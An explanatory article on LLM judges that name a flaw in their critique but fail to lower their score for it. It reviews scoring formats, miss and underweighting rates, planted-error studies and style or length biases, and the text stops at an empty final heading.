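# LLM judges that notice a flaw but do not count it in the verdict

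## How an LLM judge reaches a verdict, and where a flaw can be lost

An LLM judge is a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, that scores a text or chooses between several. The text is usually another model's response to a user, but it may also be a student's proof, a research paper or software. Most judges produce a verdict (a score, a pass or fail, or a choice between responses) and a critique, which gives the written reasons for the verdict. A judge can name a serious error in its critique and still give a high score. *RealMath-Eval* (2026), which compared LLM judges with expert graders of mathematics, describes two cases in which the judge named the student's key error but still scored the solution too high.

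LLM judges are used mainly because human grading is slow and expensive. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, found that OpenAI's GPT-4 agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as humans agreed with each other. *LLMs-as-Judges*, a survey by Li, Dong and colleagues (2024), lists uses such as ranking models on benchmarks (standard sets of test questions), labelling data and picking the best of several candidate responses. Gu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge*, add academic peer review, where submissions have grown sharply.

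Judges also supply reward signals in training. A model produces responses, a judge scores them, and the training procedure makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a setup in which the reward comes entirely from the judge's verdicts. A flaw that the judge mentions in its critique but does not count in its verdict therefore has no effect on what the model learns.

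### The usual formats

Zheng and colleagues described three formats for LLM judges in 2023, and the textbook *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the same three. In single-answer scoring, the judge scores one response, often from 1 to 10. In pairwise comparison, it picks the better of two responses to the same question or declares a tie. In reference-guided scoring, it also gets a correct or exemplary answer to check against. Designers can add a reference to either of the other two formats.

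In pairwise comparison, the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of models, so ten models make 45 pairs and a hundred make 4,950. Single-answer scoring avoids this, but it can miss small differences between responses, and its scores may shift when the judge model changes. A reference answer helps where one exists. *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) had judges score each response separately from 1 to 5, took the higher-scoring response in each pair as the winner, and compared the winners with human labels. Adding references raised average accuracy across 11 open models from 67.8% to 73.6%.

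The formats can also contradict each other. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) had judges score each answer twice, averaged the two scores, and checked whether the higher-scoring answer also won the head-to-head comparison. Often it didn't, and even GPT-5-Chat, one of the more consistent judges, did poorly on the harder questions. So a flaw that makes a response lose in one format may not affect the verdict in another.

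Many judges also work from a rubric, a list of criteria each stating one requirement. Some rubrics assign points to the criteria. Many others leave the judge to decide how much each criterion matters, and this discretion is a common reason that a judge notices a flaw but does not count it in the verdict.

### Four steps, and one late train

A flaw lowers the verdict only if the judge detects it, rates its severity (how much it should matter), combines it with its other findings, and states a verdict that reflects the result. These four steps are a way to classify failures, and the model may not carry them out as separate stages internally.

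Take an invented case. A traveller pastes in a railway timetable and asks which train to catch to reach the airport by 14:00. The response recommends the 13:10, which arrives at 14:25. The right answer was the 12:40. Otherwise the response is excellent: it gives the fare and the platform, with some sensible advice about luggage. A sound verdict would be 2 or 3 out of 10, and the judge gives 8. That could have happened in four ways:

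- **Detection.** The critique praises the clear layout and never mentions the arrival time.
- **Severity.** The critique notes that the train gets in "slightly after" 14:00 and treats this as a small slip.
- **Aggregation.** The critique calls the late arrival a serious error, then lets the fare, the platform and the luggage advice make up for it.
- **Stating the verdict.** The critique concludes that the response fails the traveller and deserves a very low mark. The number underneath is still 8.

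The first is a missed flaw. The other three are cases of underweighting, in which the judge names a flaw that should lower the verdict but lowers it too little or not at all.

Judges miss some flaws because they are not shown the text needed to detect them. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) gives the example of a user who asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house. The system under test retrieved three passages and answered that they did not settle the question, though one of them gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot. A judge that saw only the answer found no error in three separate runs, but flagged the error when it was also shown the passages. Using a more expensive judge did not make up for the missing source. On one benchmark of factual errors, three judges whose prices differed more than tenfold had a balanced accuracy (where 0.5 is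 chance) between 0.565 and 0.587 without the source and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it.

A judge can also miss an error that it is capable of finding. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 could solve an elementary mathematics problem when asked it separately, but misjudged answers to the same problem because the wrong answers misled it. In a test on ten mathematics questions, GPT-4 accepted an incorrect answer in 14 of 20 trials with the default prompt and in 3 of 20 when given a reference solution.

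Judging severity requires a scale, even an unwritten one. *ERRORQUAKE* (2026) defines one from 0 to 4. A wrong middle name in an otherwise correct answer is a minor imprecision (1.0), the wrong year for a major event is a moderate error (2.0), and an answer built around a wrong central claim is a major one (3.0). Judges left to their own scale can get the order badly wrong. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, Wahi (2026) reports a contract that contained a stray semicolon and an illegal 36-month initial term with automatic renewal. The system under test correctly flagged the term, but the judge failed the system for not flagging the semicolon.

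Another of Wahi's cases is hard to classify as a failure of detection or of severity. A software library silently discarded every error, and the judge described this as "defensive" error handling and gave the library 4 out of 5. The judge had clearly read the relevant code, but its critique presented the fault as a merit. Under a strict count, this would be a miss because the critique never names a flaw.

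Aggregation is often hidden because the prompt asks only for the result. A prompt in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) lists helpfulness, accuracy, clarity and completeness, gives no weights, and asks for a single integer from 0 to 100 with no explanation. Zhang, Goel and Ahmad (2026), in *When the Judge Should Not Decide*, give an example of what a single score can hide. Asked for the capital of the country that hosted the 2022 World Cup, a model reasons that Qatar hosted it, that the capital of Qatar is Dubai, and that the answer is therefore Dubai. The last step follows from the one before and the response reads well, so a single "quality" score can be high without showing that good logic made up for a false fact.

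The last step, expressing the judgment as a score, can affect the verdict. *Same Judgment, Different Scores* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) kept the prompt, responses, criteria and judge fixed and changed only the number scale. After conversion to a common range of 0 to 100, 14.2% of scores differed by more than 10 points from those on a 0-to-5 scale. Some of that may be ordinary variation between runs, since each scale required a fresh judgment, but the choice of scale clearly mattered, as the rate reached 24.0% for a scale running from 0.74 to 1.48. It is rarer for the verdict to be lost entirely. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) found that fewer than 3% of outputs failed to yield a usable score, for example because the judge wrote "high" or "7–8" where the prompt wanted one integer, or ran out of space before reaching the score.

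The order of the score and the critique also matters, because a critique written after the score cannot have informed it. Wahi moved the critique ahead of the score without changing the rubric, and exact agreement with the reference scores rose from 42.6% to 51.9% over 54 code repositories. For 39 of these, the reference scores came from a model calibrated on human scores. In the training study by Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, critiques written after the verdict supported it more often in seven of eight settings, and accuracy was highest with that order in five of eight. Those critiques may have supported the verdict more often only because they rationalised it.

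### The miss rate and the underweighting rate

Two rates measure the first step separately from the other three. The **miss rate** is the share of flaws that the critique never names. The **underweighting rate** is the share of *named* flaws that the verdict does not penalise. A judge that finds very few flaws can still have a low underweighting rate, because missed flaws are left out of the denominator.

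Suppose researchers insert 100 planted errors, known mistakes in responses that were otherwise sound. The judge names 60 of them and penalises 42. It has missed 40, a miss rate of 40%. Of the 60 it named, 18 went unpenalised, an underweighting rate of 30%. With N flaws, a miss rate m and an underweighting rate u, the number of flaws both named and penalised is

N × (1 − m) × (1 − u) = 100 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 42.

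If the judge's detection improves so that it names 80 errors, and the underweighting rate stays the same, it penalises 56 instead of 42. The number of errors it names but does not penalise also rises, from 18 to 24. Even perfect detection would raise the number penalised only to 70. Removing underweighting without improving detection would raise it to 60. Which change is worth more depends on the two rates, and neither can be worked out from the judge's overall accuracy.

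Both rates depend on decisions about counting, such as what a critique must say to "name" a flaw. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) tested models on answers that relied on a clause no longer in force. When any complaint counted as a catch, Qwen2.5 14B caught 62% of the faults and Gemma caught 76%. When the complaint had to give the right reason, that the clause had been replaced, the figures fell to 33% and 24%. The stricter rule is better but hard to apply; a human annotator agreed with the automatic scorer on only 35 of 50 replies.

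Whether a judge penalised a flaw enough is a matter of opinion unless there is a standard to measure the verdict against. With planted errors, researchers can compare the verdict on the flawed response with the verdict on the sound original. A rubric can also set the standard in advance. In *The Last Human-Written Paper* (2026), the rubric prescribed how far a score should drop after a critical finding, and the LLM judge's scores did not drop that far even where it had correctly flagged the flaw as critical.

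Critiques also omit some of what affects the verdict. In *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) took cases where a judge had correctly preferred a sound answer to one with a planted error, and checked whether the critique identified the relevant error or point of comparison. On a set of hard items, 92% of critiques from Claude Haiku 4.5 did, compared with 44% from Gemini 2.5 Flash. The samples were small (the interval for Gemini runs from 11% to 78%), and the model that checked the critiques was somewhat too strict. Still, some flaws evidently lower a verdict without appearing in the critique. The miss rate is based on what the judge wrote, so it counts these flaws as missed and may overstate how many the judge failed to register.

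### A verdict as a weighted sum

A simple model helps in thinking about aggregation. Write the verdict as

V = Σ wₖ sₖ

where sₖ is the score on criterion k, wₖ is the weight of that criterion, and the weights add up to 1. Return to the late train, and compare that response with a terse one that names the right train and adds nothing else. The scores are invented, and whatever weight accuracy does not take is split equally between the other two criteria.

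| Response | Accuracy | Completeness | Clarity | V if accuracy weighs 0.6 | V if accuracy weighs 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong train, full advice | 2 | 9 | 9 | 4.8 | 7.6 |
| Right train, bare answer | 10 | 5 | 6 | 8.2 | 6.4 |

The scores on each criterion are the same in both columns, so the change in weights alone changes the winner. When the weight on accuracy is below about 0.30, the response that makes the traveller late wins.

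Some rubrics state their weights. For the training reward in Zhang and colleagues' study, the judge answers true or false for each criterion, and a formula adds up the weights of the criteria the response meets and divides by the total of the positive weights. If three criteria carry 5, 3 and 2 points and a response fails only the first, its reward is 0.5. Without stated weights, a judge still reaches verdicts as if it were applying some. Researchers can estimate these **implicit weights** by measuring how much verdicts change when one quality changes and the rest stay the same.

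A reader cannot tell from the verdict alone whether a judge went wrong on severity or on aggregation. Suppose an error lowers V by 1.6 points. The judge may have cut the accuracy score by 8 points at a weight of 0.2, or by 2 points at a weight of 0.8. To tell these apart, the reader needs separate scores for each criterion, or a critique in which the judge states how serious the error is.

The formula is not a literal account of what happens inside a language model. It also assumes that enough merit elsewhere can always offset a failure. Some scoring rules avoid this assumption by adding a gate, as in *The Confident Liar* (2026), where one critical issue sets the whole score to zero.

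### What does not count as underweighting

A judge can be right to name a flaw and still give a high score, because some flaws are trivial. If a long biography is correct except for a middle name, a good judge will mention the error and take off little or nothing.

Other flaws result from what the task asked for. A two-sentence summary will leave out caveats, and a judge can note the omission and still give full marks. Pairwise comparison often produces similar cases, because both responses may be flawed and the judge has to choose one. The judge can reasonably name an error in the winner if the loser contains a worse one. The late train should count against the response, however, because the traveller asked to arrive by 14:00 and no amount of luggage advice makes up for missing that time.

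A judge may also complain about a flaw that does not exist. For example, it may allege an error in a correct calculation and then rightly score the response highly. The mistake is in the critique, so this should not count as underweighting. False complaints are common enough to matter. The models in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* also flagged a large share of the matched correct answers. Planting errors reduces this problem, because researchers know where the real flaw is and can ignore complaints about anything else. In ordinary grading, someone has to confirm that the flaw exists and should have counted against the response before treating the case as underweighting.

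## Experiments with planted errors

In the simplest experiment, a judge scores a sound response and a copy with a planted error, and researchers check whether the flawed copy gets a lower score.

### Does the score fall?

*Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists* (Doddapaneni, Khan and colleagues, 2024) describes an early large test of this kind, using a collection called FBI. OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo answered 500 prompts and then rewrote its answers to introduce specified errors. Seventeen graduate students checked the results and accepted an error only if they thought it should lower the score. Of the 2,400 altered answers in the collection, 1,884 contain an error from one of 22 categories, spread over long-form writing, facts, following instructions and reasoning. The other 516 contain harmless changes, such as paraphrases, that should not affect the score.

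GPT-4-Turbo also served as the main judge. With a plain prompt that asked for a critique and a score, it gave the flawed and sound versions the same score for 57% of long-form errors, 54% of factual errors and 25% of reasoning errors. Other judges of the time mostly did worse. On factual errors, Gemini 1.5 Pro gave both versions the same score in 73% of cases, Claude 3 Opus in 84% and Llama 3 70B in 95%.

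The results behind these averages vary widely by kind of error. GPT-4-Turbo lowered its score for 82 of 91 answers that had been made incoherent, but for only 20 of 100 with spelling mistakes. The spelling result is weak evidence against the judge, since a long answer with a few misspellings may deserve the same whole-number mark. It is more worrying that the judge left the score unchanged for 43 of 97 answers in which the working was right and only the final result was wrong.

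Adding a rubric made the results worse, raising the share of unchanged scores to 85% for long-form errors and 73% for factual ones. The scale may be part of the reason, because the rubric ran from 1 to 3 and left no room for small deductions. But widening it to 1 to 5 helped only slightly. Harmless changes moved the score 29% of the time with the plain prompt and only 4% with the rubric. The rubric therefore seems to have made scores steadier in general, reducing deserved penalties as well as noise. This also means that some of the score drops under the plain prompt were probably due to chance. This was a general-purpose rubric, and researchers have since tested other kinds.

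Failure rates were lower when judges had a reference answer, at 26% for long-form errors and 11% for factual ones, but failure was also defined differently. With a reference, a judge failed only if it gave the flawed answer a perfect 10, so a 9 counted as a success. GPT-4-Turbo caught 392 long-form errors by this standard, but it gave 215 of those answers a 9. It also withheld the perfect score from 37% of the answers with harmless changes. Llama 3 70B caught nearly every error because it marked harshly, giving full marks to only 13% of the harmless versions.

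The flawed answer was also a copy of the reference in which GPT-4-Turbo had planted an error, so the judge could compare two nearly identical texts. In ordinary use, a reference is rarely that close to the answer being judged. Kumar and colleagues found that a reference helped on questions with a single answer but not on news summaries, where many different summaries are acceptable. Balanced accuracy was 0.552 with only a correct reference summary and 0.565 with neither reference nor source article. Providing the source article raised precision (the share of complaints that point to a real defect), but adding the reference summary removed 82% of that gain.

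Pairwise comparison gave mixed results in FBI. To count as a success, the judge had to pick the sound answer in both orders of presentation. With a plain prompt, GPT-4-Turbo failed to do so for 46% of factual errors and 77% of long-form errors. The first result was somewhat better than with single-answer scoring, and the second was much worse. Most failures were ties or choices that changed with the order. In the 528 long-form pairs, the judge never chose the flawed answer both times. The exception was a set of 81 pairs in which the flawed answer made an unwarranted assumption about the request. The judge chose the flawed answer in 43 of them. When the prompt named a quality to judge by and gave more detailed rules, that number rose to 65.

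### Reading the critiques behind unchanged scores

A judge that gives a flawed answer the same score as the sound one may have missed the error, or noticed it without lowering the score. To find out which, Doddapaneni and colleagues collected the critiques from single-answer cases where this happened and asked a second model, GPT-3.5-Turbo, whether each critique reported any mistake. If it did, the judge appears to have underweighted the error; otherwise, the case is a miss.

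The number errors, such as 1887 for 1987, make a good worked example. The judge was GPT-4-Turbo, scoring single answers with a prompt that told it to assess one named quality, or axis. For factual questions the axis was hallucination, meaning made-up content. There were 74 errors:

- The score fell for 18 of them and stayed the same for 56.
- Of the 56 critiques that went with unchanged scores, 16 reported a mistake.
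- The other 40 reported none, which gives a miss rate of 40 out of 74, or 54%.

Nobody checked whether the critiques named the 18 errors that did lower the score. If they named all 18, the judge named 34 errors and left 16 of them unpenalised, an underweighting rate of 47%.

With the plain prompt, the score fell for 30 of the same 74 errors and stayed the same for 44. Only 3 of those 44 critiques reported a mistake. The miss rate was almost identical, at 55%, but the underweighting rate, on the same assumption, was only 9%. Naming the axis therefore hardly affected how many number errors GPT-4-Turbo noticed, but it did affect how many of the noticed errors lowered the score.

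The same holds for factual errors as a whole. Out of 483, GPT-4-Turbo either penalised the error or reported a mistake in 241 cases with the plain prompt and 238 with the named axis. But the number of cases where it reported a mistake without penalising it rose from 21 to 111. Most of the loss therefore came after detection, although the scores alone would suggest that the axis had made the judge worse at spotting false facts. In the other three groups of errors, the named axis also increased the misses.

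Adding up all four groups gives the totals below. The plain prompt's row is 14 short of the full 1,884.

| Prompt | Score fell | Score unchanged, mistake reported | Score unchanged, no mistake reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 966 | 140 | 764 |
| Named axis | 620 | 219 | 1,045 |
| Rubric | 616 | 132 | 1,136 |
| Named axis and rubric | 584 | 204 | 1,096 |

When the judge left a score unchanged, it had usually missed the error. Depending on the prompt, only 10% to 17% of the unchanged scores came with a critique that reported a mistake. If GPT-4-Turbo had penalised every mistake it reported under the plain prompt, it would still have left 764 errors unpenalised, down from 904.

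Underweighting was more common for some kinds of error than for others. With the plain prompt, 19 answers that did more than the user had asked kept their score, and 12 of their critiques reported a mistake. A judge might reasonably treat extra material as harmless, even though the students thought it should lower the score. Underweighting is harder to excuse when the final result is wrong. 43 answers with a wrong final result scored as well as the correct ones, and 16 of their critiques reported a mistake.

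These counts are rough and can be too high or too low. GPT-3.5-Turbo checked critiques for any reported mistake, so a critique counted even if it missed the planted error and complained about something else, real or imagined. Running the same check on critiques of the sound answers would have shown how common such complaints were, but Doddapaneni and colleagues ran it only on critiques of the flawed ones. The counts also leave out cases in which the score fell too little for the seriousness of the error, because any drop counted as a penalty. Finally, the method assumes that a judge's written reasons are its real ones, which may not be true.

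### Newer judges, with images

*Seeing Isn't Believing* (Khan, Suryanarayanan and colleagues, 2026) repeated FBI's design with four newer judges that accept both images and text: Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Qwen3.5. Its collection, FOCUS, contains 4,089 altered items, including 992 with only harmless changes. In some items the response is a text about an image, and in the rest it is an image that a model generated from a written prompt. Human annotators again checked the alterations.

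One picture shows a man running through a station to catch a train to Chicago. The correct answer is that he should go to Track 4 and has five minutes to spare. The flawed answer uses the Miami train's row on the departure board, so it gives Track 7 and thirty minutes. Its arithmetic is right and it is just as well written, so a judge has to check the board to find the error.

Each figure in the table is the share of cases in which the change did not affect the verdict, averaged over the four judges. For a pair with a real error, this means the judge did not reliably pick the version without the error. An ideal judge would have 0% in the error columns and 100% in the columns for harmless changes.

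| Format and prompt | Text about images: errors | Text about images: harmless changes | Generated images: errors | Generated images: harmless changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-answer, plain | 40% | 46% | 52% | 62% |
| Single-answer, named axes | 28% | 33% | 39% | 49% |
| Pairwise, plain | 16% | 15% | 33% | 28% |
| Pairwise, named axes | 14% | 15% | 23% | 14% |

Pairwise comparison caught far more errors than single-answer scoring. For text about images, the average failure rate under the plain prompt fell from 40% to 16%. But across all the pairwise prompts and judges, the verdict treated a harmless change as harmless in only 11% to 35% of cases, even though the prompt let the judge call the two responses equally good. Khan and colleagues suggest that judges asked to compare two responses tend to prefer one even when neither is worse. Pairwise comparison is therefore a good way to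 find the worse of two responses when one is worse, but not to find out whether they differ in quality.

Single-answer scores were noisy too. With the plain prompt, the score changed for 60% of the errors in text about images and for 54% of the harmless edits. Many of the apparent detections may therefore have been ordinary variation in scoring, though the comparison is rough because the two sets of edits are different.

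The same problem affects the result for named axes, which Khan and colleagues recommend. The judge gave separate scores for qualities such as relevance, trustworthiness and completeness, and an error counted as detected if the score changed on any axis relevant to it, so more scores meant more chances for one to change. In single-answer scoring, named axes cut failures on real errors by 11 points for text about images and 13 points for generated images, but they also increased reactions to harmless changes by 13 points in both cases. The judges seem to have become more sensitive to any change rather than better at judging. The pairwise results for text about images are a little more encouraging, since failures on errors fell by nearly 3 points and the judges did no worse on harmless changes.

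A general rubric without axes did not help in single-answer scoring. A reference answer worked less well than it had in FBI. Scoring with a reference was better than single-answer scoring without one, but usually worse than pairwise comparison with named axes. The results also depended on which reference the judge saw. When Khan and colleagues replaced the original reference with a newly generated one that was also correct, Gemini 3.1 Pro's failure rate rose from 15.1% to 18.8% on text about images but fell from 21.7% to 16.5% on generated images.

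Gemini 3.1 Pro had the lowest failure rates in most of the pairwise tests. It may have had an advantage because Gemini models also produced the sound responses and the planted errors.

All of these results used the highest available reasoning setting, which lets a model reason at length before answering, but lower settings were sometimes better. In single-answer scoring with axes and a rubric, more reasoning helped with text about images, but the medium setting was best for generated images. In pairwise comparison with axes and rules, more reasoning generally raised the failure rate for both text and images. The researchers could only guess why, because they couldn't see the models' reasoning.

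They also repeated the critique check, using Gemini 2.5 Flash to read the critiques, but only for the Gemini judge. As in FBI, the check looked for whether a critique reported any error. Counting those reports as detections improved the results only a little, and the judge still missed errors more often than it named them without penalising them. Errors that were named but not penalised were more common in single-answer scoring than in pairwise comparison.

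One likely reason is that the two responses in these pairs were nearly identical, so the judge had little besides the planted error to decide on. When scoring a single answer from 1 to 5, the judge could name the error and still give a 5 as the closest score. Real pairs usually differ in many ways, so the closer link between critique and verdict may not hold for them.

### Checking for the planted error itself

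Li and colleagues used a stricter check in their Conditional Accuracy Profiles. They built 2,092 pairs, each with a correct answer and a flawed version of it. GPT-4o made each flawed version by inventing a fact, reversing a logical relationship, turning a qualified claim into an absolute one, or deleting an essential condition, such as a warning about when a treatment is unsafe. Seven judges wrote a short critique of each pair and then chose the better answer.

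Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked the critiques separately from the verdicts. It saw both answers and the type of error, and it failed any critique that named a different error. Of 700 critiques that accompanied correct verdicts, 622 (89%) passed, so these judges could usually explain their correct choices.

Li and colleagues also estimated how often a judge got both the verdict and the critique right on 245 hard pairs, on each of which at least one judge had chosen wrongly. They multiplied each judge's accuracy by the share of its critiques that passed when its verdict was correct. For GPT-4o-mini that share was 75%, though this figure is very uncertain, with an interval from 25% to 100%. Because its verdict was rarely correct, GPT-4o-mini got both right on an estimated 20.3% of the pairs, compared with 76.9% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

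A human annotator agreed with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 110 of 120 critiques. In all ten disagreements, the model marked as failing a critique that the annotator would have passed, and six involved a deleted condition. The annotator could see the model's decisions, so the true agreement may be lower.

In this design, a judge that underweighted a planted error would name it in its critique but still prefer the flawed answer. Li and colleagues checked critiques only where the verdict was correct, so they did not count such cases. With the answers in their original order, all seven judges chose correctly on 1,847 of the 2,092 pairs, so no judge could have underweighted the error on more than 12% of them. This limit applies only to this set of pairs. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 planted the errors instead of GPT-4o, accuracy fell by up to 40 points.

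Another set of 139 pairs comes closer to ordinary grading, because both answers have faults. Gemini 2.5 Pro added a minor flaw to each sound answer and one or two true and useful statements to each flawed one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 preferred the sound answer in 80.8% of the pairs where the planted error was an invented fact, but in only 36.7% of those where it was a deleted condition. Five of the seven judges were below 50% on the deleted conditions, though there were only 30 such pairs, so the exact figures are uncertain. Only the critiques behind the wrong verdicts could show whether the judges overlooked the missing condition or noticed it and decided that the extra statements mattered more.

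## What outweighs an error: detail, completeness and style

Researchers estimate a judge's implicit weights to find out which qualities can outweigh a flaw. One method is to collect the judge's verdict on each criterion along with its overall verdict, then check which criterion verdicts best predict the overall one. If the overall verdict follows completeness closely and barely changes with correctness, completeness has the larger weight.

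### Style and the overall score

Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) applied this method in *Style Outweighs Substance* to Arena-Hard-Auto, a benchmark of 500 questions on which a judge compares each model's responses with those of an early version of GPT-4. They rewrote the prompt so that the judge compared the two responses on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, gave a short reason for each, and then chose an overall winner. The prompt did not specify how to weight these criteria, but it instructed the judge not to favour longer responses.

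The table gives the correlation between each criterion and the overall score, averaged over four judges from OpenAI and Anthropic. A correlation of 1 means two scores rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means they have no linear relationship.

| Criterion | Correlation with overall score |
|---|---|
| Style | 0.999 |
| Completeness | 0.963 |
| Correctness | 0.881 |
| Safety | 0.727 |
| Conciseness | 0.114 |

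Style scores correlated almost perfectly with overall scores for every judge. But 0.881 is also a strong correlation, so the judges were hardly ignoring correctness. These correlations use each model's total scores over many questions, so they can't show that style decided any particular verdict.

They are not weights either, because responses that are good in one way tend to be good in others. Take a judge whose verdict depends only on style, and suppose that style and correctness correlate at 0.8. Correctness will then correlate at 0.8 with the verdict even though its weight is zero. If the judge gives the two criteria equal weight instead, each will correlate with the verdict at about 0.95. For two criteria with the same spread, weights w₁ and w₂, and a correlation r between them, the correlation of the first with the verdict is

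(w₁ + r w₂) / √(w₁² + w₂² + 2r w₁w₂).

As r approaches 1, both correlations approach 1 whatever the (positive) weights are.

The ratings in this experiment overlapped heavily. Feuer and colleagues ran a factor analysis, which looks for a few common dimensions behind many ratings, on 12,000 judgments by GPT-4o. Correctness, completeness and style all depended on the same main factor to almost the same degree, with loadings between 0.80 and 0.84. These correlations are consistent with the judge forming a general impression of each response and rating everything accordingly, but also with correct responses tending to be complete and well written.

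Changing one quality at a time avoids this problem. In another experiment, Feuer and colleagues altered the top-scoring model's responses and had GPT-4o mini judge them again. The model's score fell by 13% when they changed one important fact in each response, by 63% when they compressed the responses, and by 96% when they rewrote them in a sarcastic tone.

These numbers are weaker evidence than they appear, because the changes were not equal in size. In one example, a long plan for building a chatbot advised the user to normalise some data, and the altered version advised the opposite in a single line. The compressed version of the same plan lost much of its explanation and advice, so it deserved a lower mark for completeness. The sarcastic version broke an explicit instruction in the judge's prompt, which asked for a friendly tone. Feuer and colleagues did not check whether the critiques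 named the false fact, so the loss of only 13% could mean that the judge missed errors or that it noticed them but gave them too little weight.

### Judges that agree on the details and not on the winner

A much larger study from September 2026 separates these two possibilities better. Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeProfile*, had 21 judges compare 50,013 pairs of responses, both overall and on 87 attributes such as clarity, correctness and specificity. Each attribute had its own prompt, so a judge could not simply repeat a rating it had written a few lines earlier. They then fitted a formula for each judge:

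probability of preferring response A = σ(b + Σ wₖdₖ)

Here dₖ records which response the judge thought had more of attribute k, wₖ is the weight of that attribute, b is a constant, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Estimating all the weights together reduces the weight an attribute gets merely because it often occurs with another one.

Judges differed in their priorities. Cao and colleagues split each judge's data in half, fitted weights to each half separately, and found that the two sets were very similar, with a reliability between 0.911 and 0.986. The weights of different judges had an average correlation of only 0.609. Google's Gemma-4-31B weighted following instructions above correctness, and the older Gemma-3-27B weighted empathy above correctness. A ranking of qualities found for one judge may therefore not hold for another.

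Judges that chose different winners still agreed on 85.9% of attribute comparisons, after Cao and colleagues excluded two judges that were heavily influenced by the order of the responses. For one pair of home-workout plans, all 19 judges found plan B more specific, and all 18 that gave a consistent answer on insight found plan A more insightful, but the 19 split 8 to 11 on which plan was better. When two judges agreed on every attribute that both had judged consistently, and there were at least 20 such attributes, they still chose different winners 14.5% of the time.

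The pattern is less clear for factual errors, because judges that disagree about a flawed response often disagree about whether it is accurate, not only about how much accuracy matters. When two judges chose different winners, they agreed on which response was more factually accurate in only 64.2% of comparisons, and on which final answer was more correct in 66.0%, where chance would give about 50%. Some apparent differences in how much weight judges give to accuracy probably arise because one judge noticed an error that the other missed.

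### A detailed wrong answer against a short right one

The most direct test is to compare a detailed answer that contains errors with a shorter correct one. Wu and Aji (2023) did this in *Style Over Substance* with 40 general-knowledge questions. GPT-4 wrote 12 versions of each answer, which the researchers edited where necessary. The versions were about 50 or 100 words long and varied in the number and kind of errors. Minor errors were mostly invented names or wrong numbers. Major errors included bad advice, such as drinking ten cups of coffee a day to relieve stress.

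GPT-4, Claude-1, paid crowd workers and experts with master's degrees then compared the versions in pairs. Wu and Aji turned the results into Elo ratings, in which a version gains points by winning, and more for beating a highly rated opponent. They later had GPT-4 compare the versions again on accuracy alone.

| Version | GPT-4, overall | GPT-4, accuracy only | Experts, overall | Crowd, overall |
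|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long, correct | 1482 | 1200 | 1162 | 1091 |
| Long, several minor errors | 1206 | 993 | 1024 | 1032 |
| Short, correct | 1096 | 1158 | 1029 | 970 |
| Long, several major errors | 861 | 794 | 892 | 1025 |

Overall, GPT-4 rated the long answers with several minor errors 110 Elo points above the short correct ones, which corresponds to an expected score of about 65%. When GPT-4 was asked to judge only accuracy, the short correct answers led by 165 points, or an expected score of about 72%, so it could evidently tell which answers were more accurate.

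That doesn't prove that it had noticed the errors when it gave its overall verdicts, since those came from separate queries. The critiques provide better evidence. Wu and Aji read them by hand and found that GPT-4 sometimes preferred a long answer with several major errors to a short correct one even though it had detected errors. These are clear cases of underweighting, but Wu and Aji did not count them, so their experiment doesn't show how often underweighting happens. They also report that GPT-4 often favoured flawed answers whose errors it had failed to detect.

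The ratings suggest that the severity of the errors mattered. Length and detail made up for several small errors, but GPT-4 rated the long answers with major errors well below the short correct ones. The prompt also told the judges to consider the level of detail, along with helpfulness, relevance and accuracy, so GPT-4 was partly doing what the prompt asked.

Xu, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *Does Context Matter?*, removed that ambiguity by giving judges an order of priorities. Their ContextualJudgeBench contains 2,000 pairs of responses based on a supplied source text. The judge must first check whether declining to answer was justified, then whether each response is faithful to the source, meaning that the source supports everything in it. Completeness matters only between equally faithful responses, and conciseness only between equally complete ones. A judge gets credit for a pair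 if it picks the right response in both presentation orders. Random guessing would earn credit 25% of the time.

OpenAI's o1, the best judge on average, chose the more faithful answer to a question in 84.4% of pairs and the more faithful summary in 59.2%. These pairs don't test whether detail outweighs an error, because the two responses are about the same length. The benchmark's completeness pairs don't test this either, because both responses are faithful.

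When two answers were equally faithful and complete, o1 did tend to prefer the longer one. The longer answers averaged 281 tokens (short pieces of text, often a word or part of one) and the shorter ones 116. The shorter answer was the better choice under the instructions, but o1 chose it in both orders only 15.3% of the time, well below the rate for guessing. There was no factual error to overlook or forgive, so this is a bias towards length rather than underweighting of an error.

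Substance competes more directly with accuracy when the source doesn't contain the answer, and one response correctly says so while the other makes something up. Both kinds of response average about 64 tokens, so length is not a factor. GPT-4o chose the honest refusal in both presentation orders in 52.0% of pairs, o1 in 48.4%, and GPT-4o mini in only 22.8%. Judges seem to credit an answer for having content, even when that content is invented.

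It is unclear whether they detected that the content was invented. Xu and colleagues used GPT-4o to check the critiques behind six judges' correct verdicts. On average, about 20 percentage points of the judges' accuracy came from correct verdicts reached on the wrong criterion. Neither this study nor *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* checked the critiques behind the wrong verdicts, where any underweighting would appear.

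Another way to find out is to ask the judge again. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) describes such a check for fact-checking judges that declare a claim true or false when the evidence conflicts. In a fresh query, the judge sees the same claim and evidence, with no verdict and no mention of fact-checking. If it recognises the conflict there, it is less likely that it gave a one-sided verdict simply because it misread the evidence. As with GPT-4's accuracy ratings, though, the judge may recognise more when asked than it took into account the first time.

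### Length without substance

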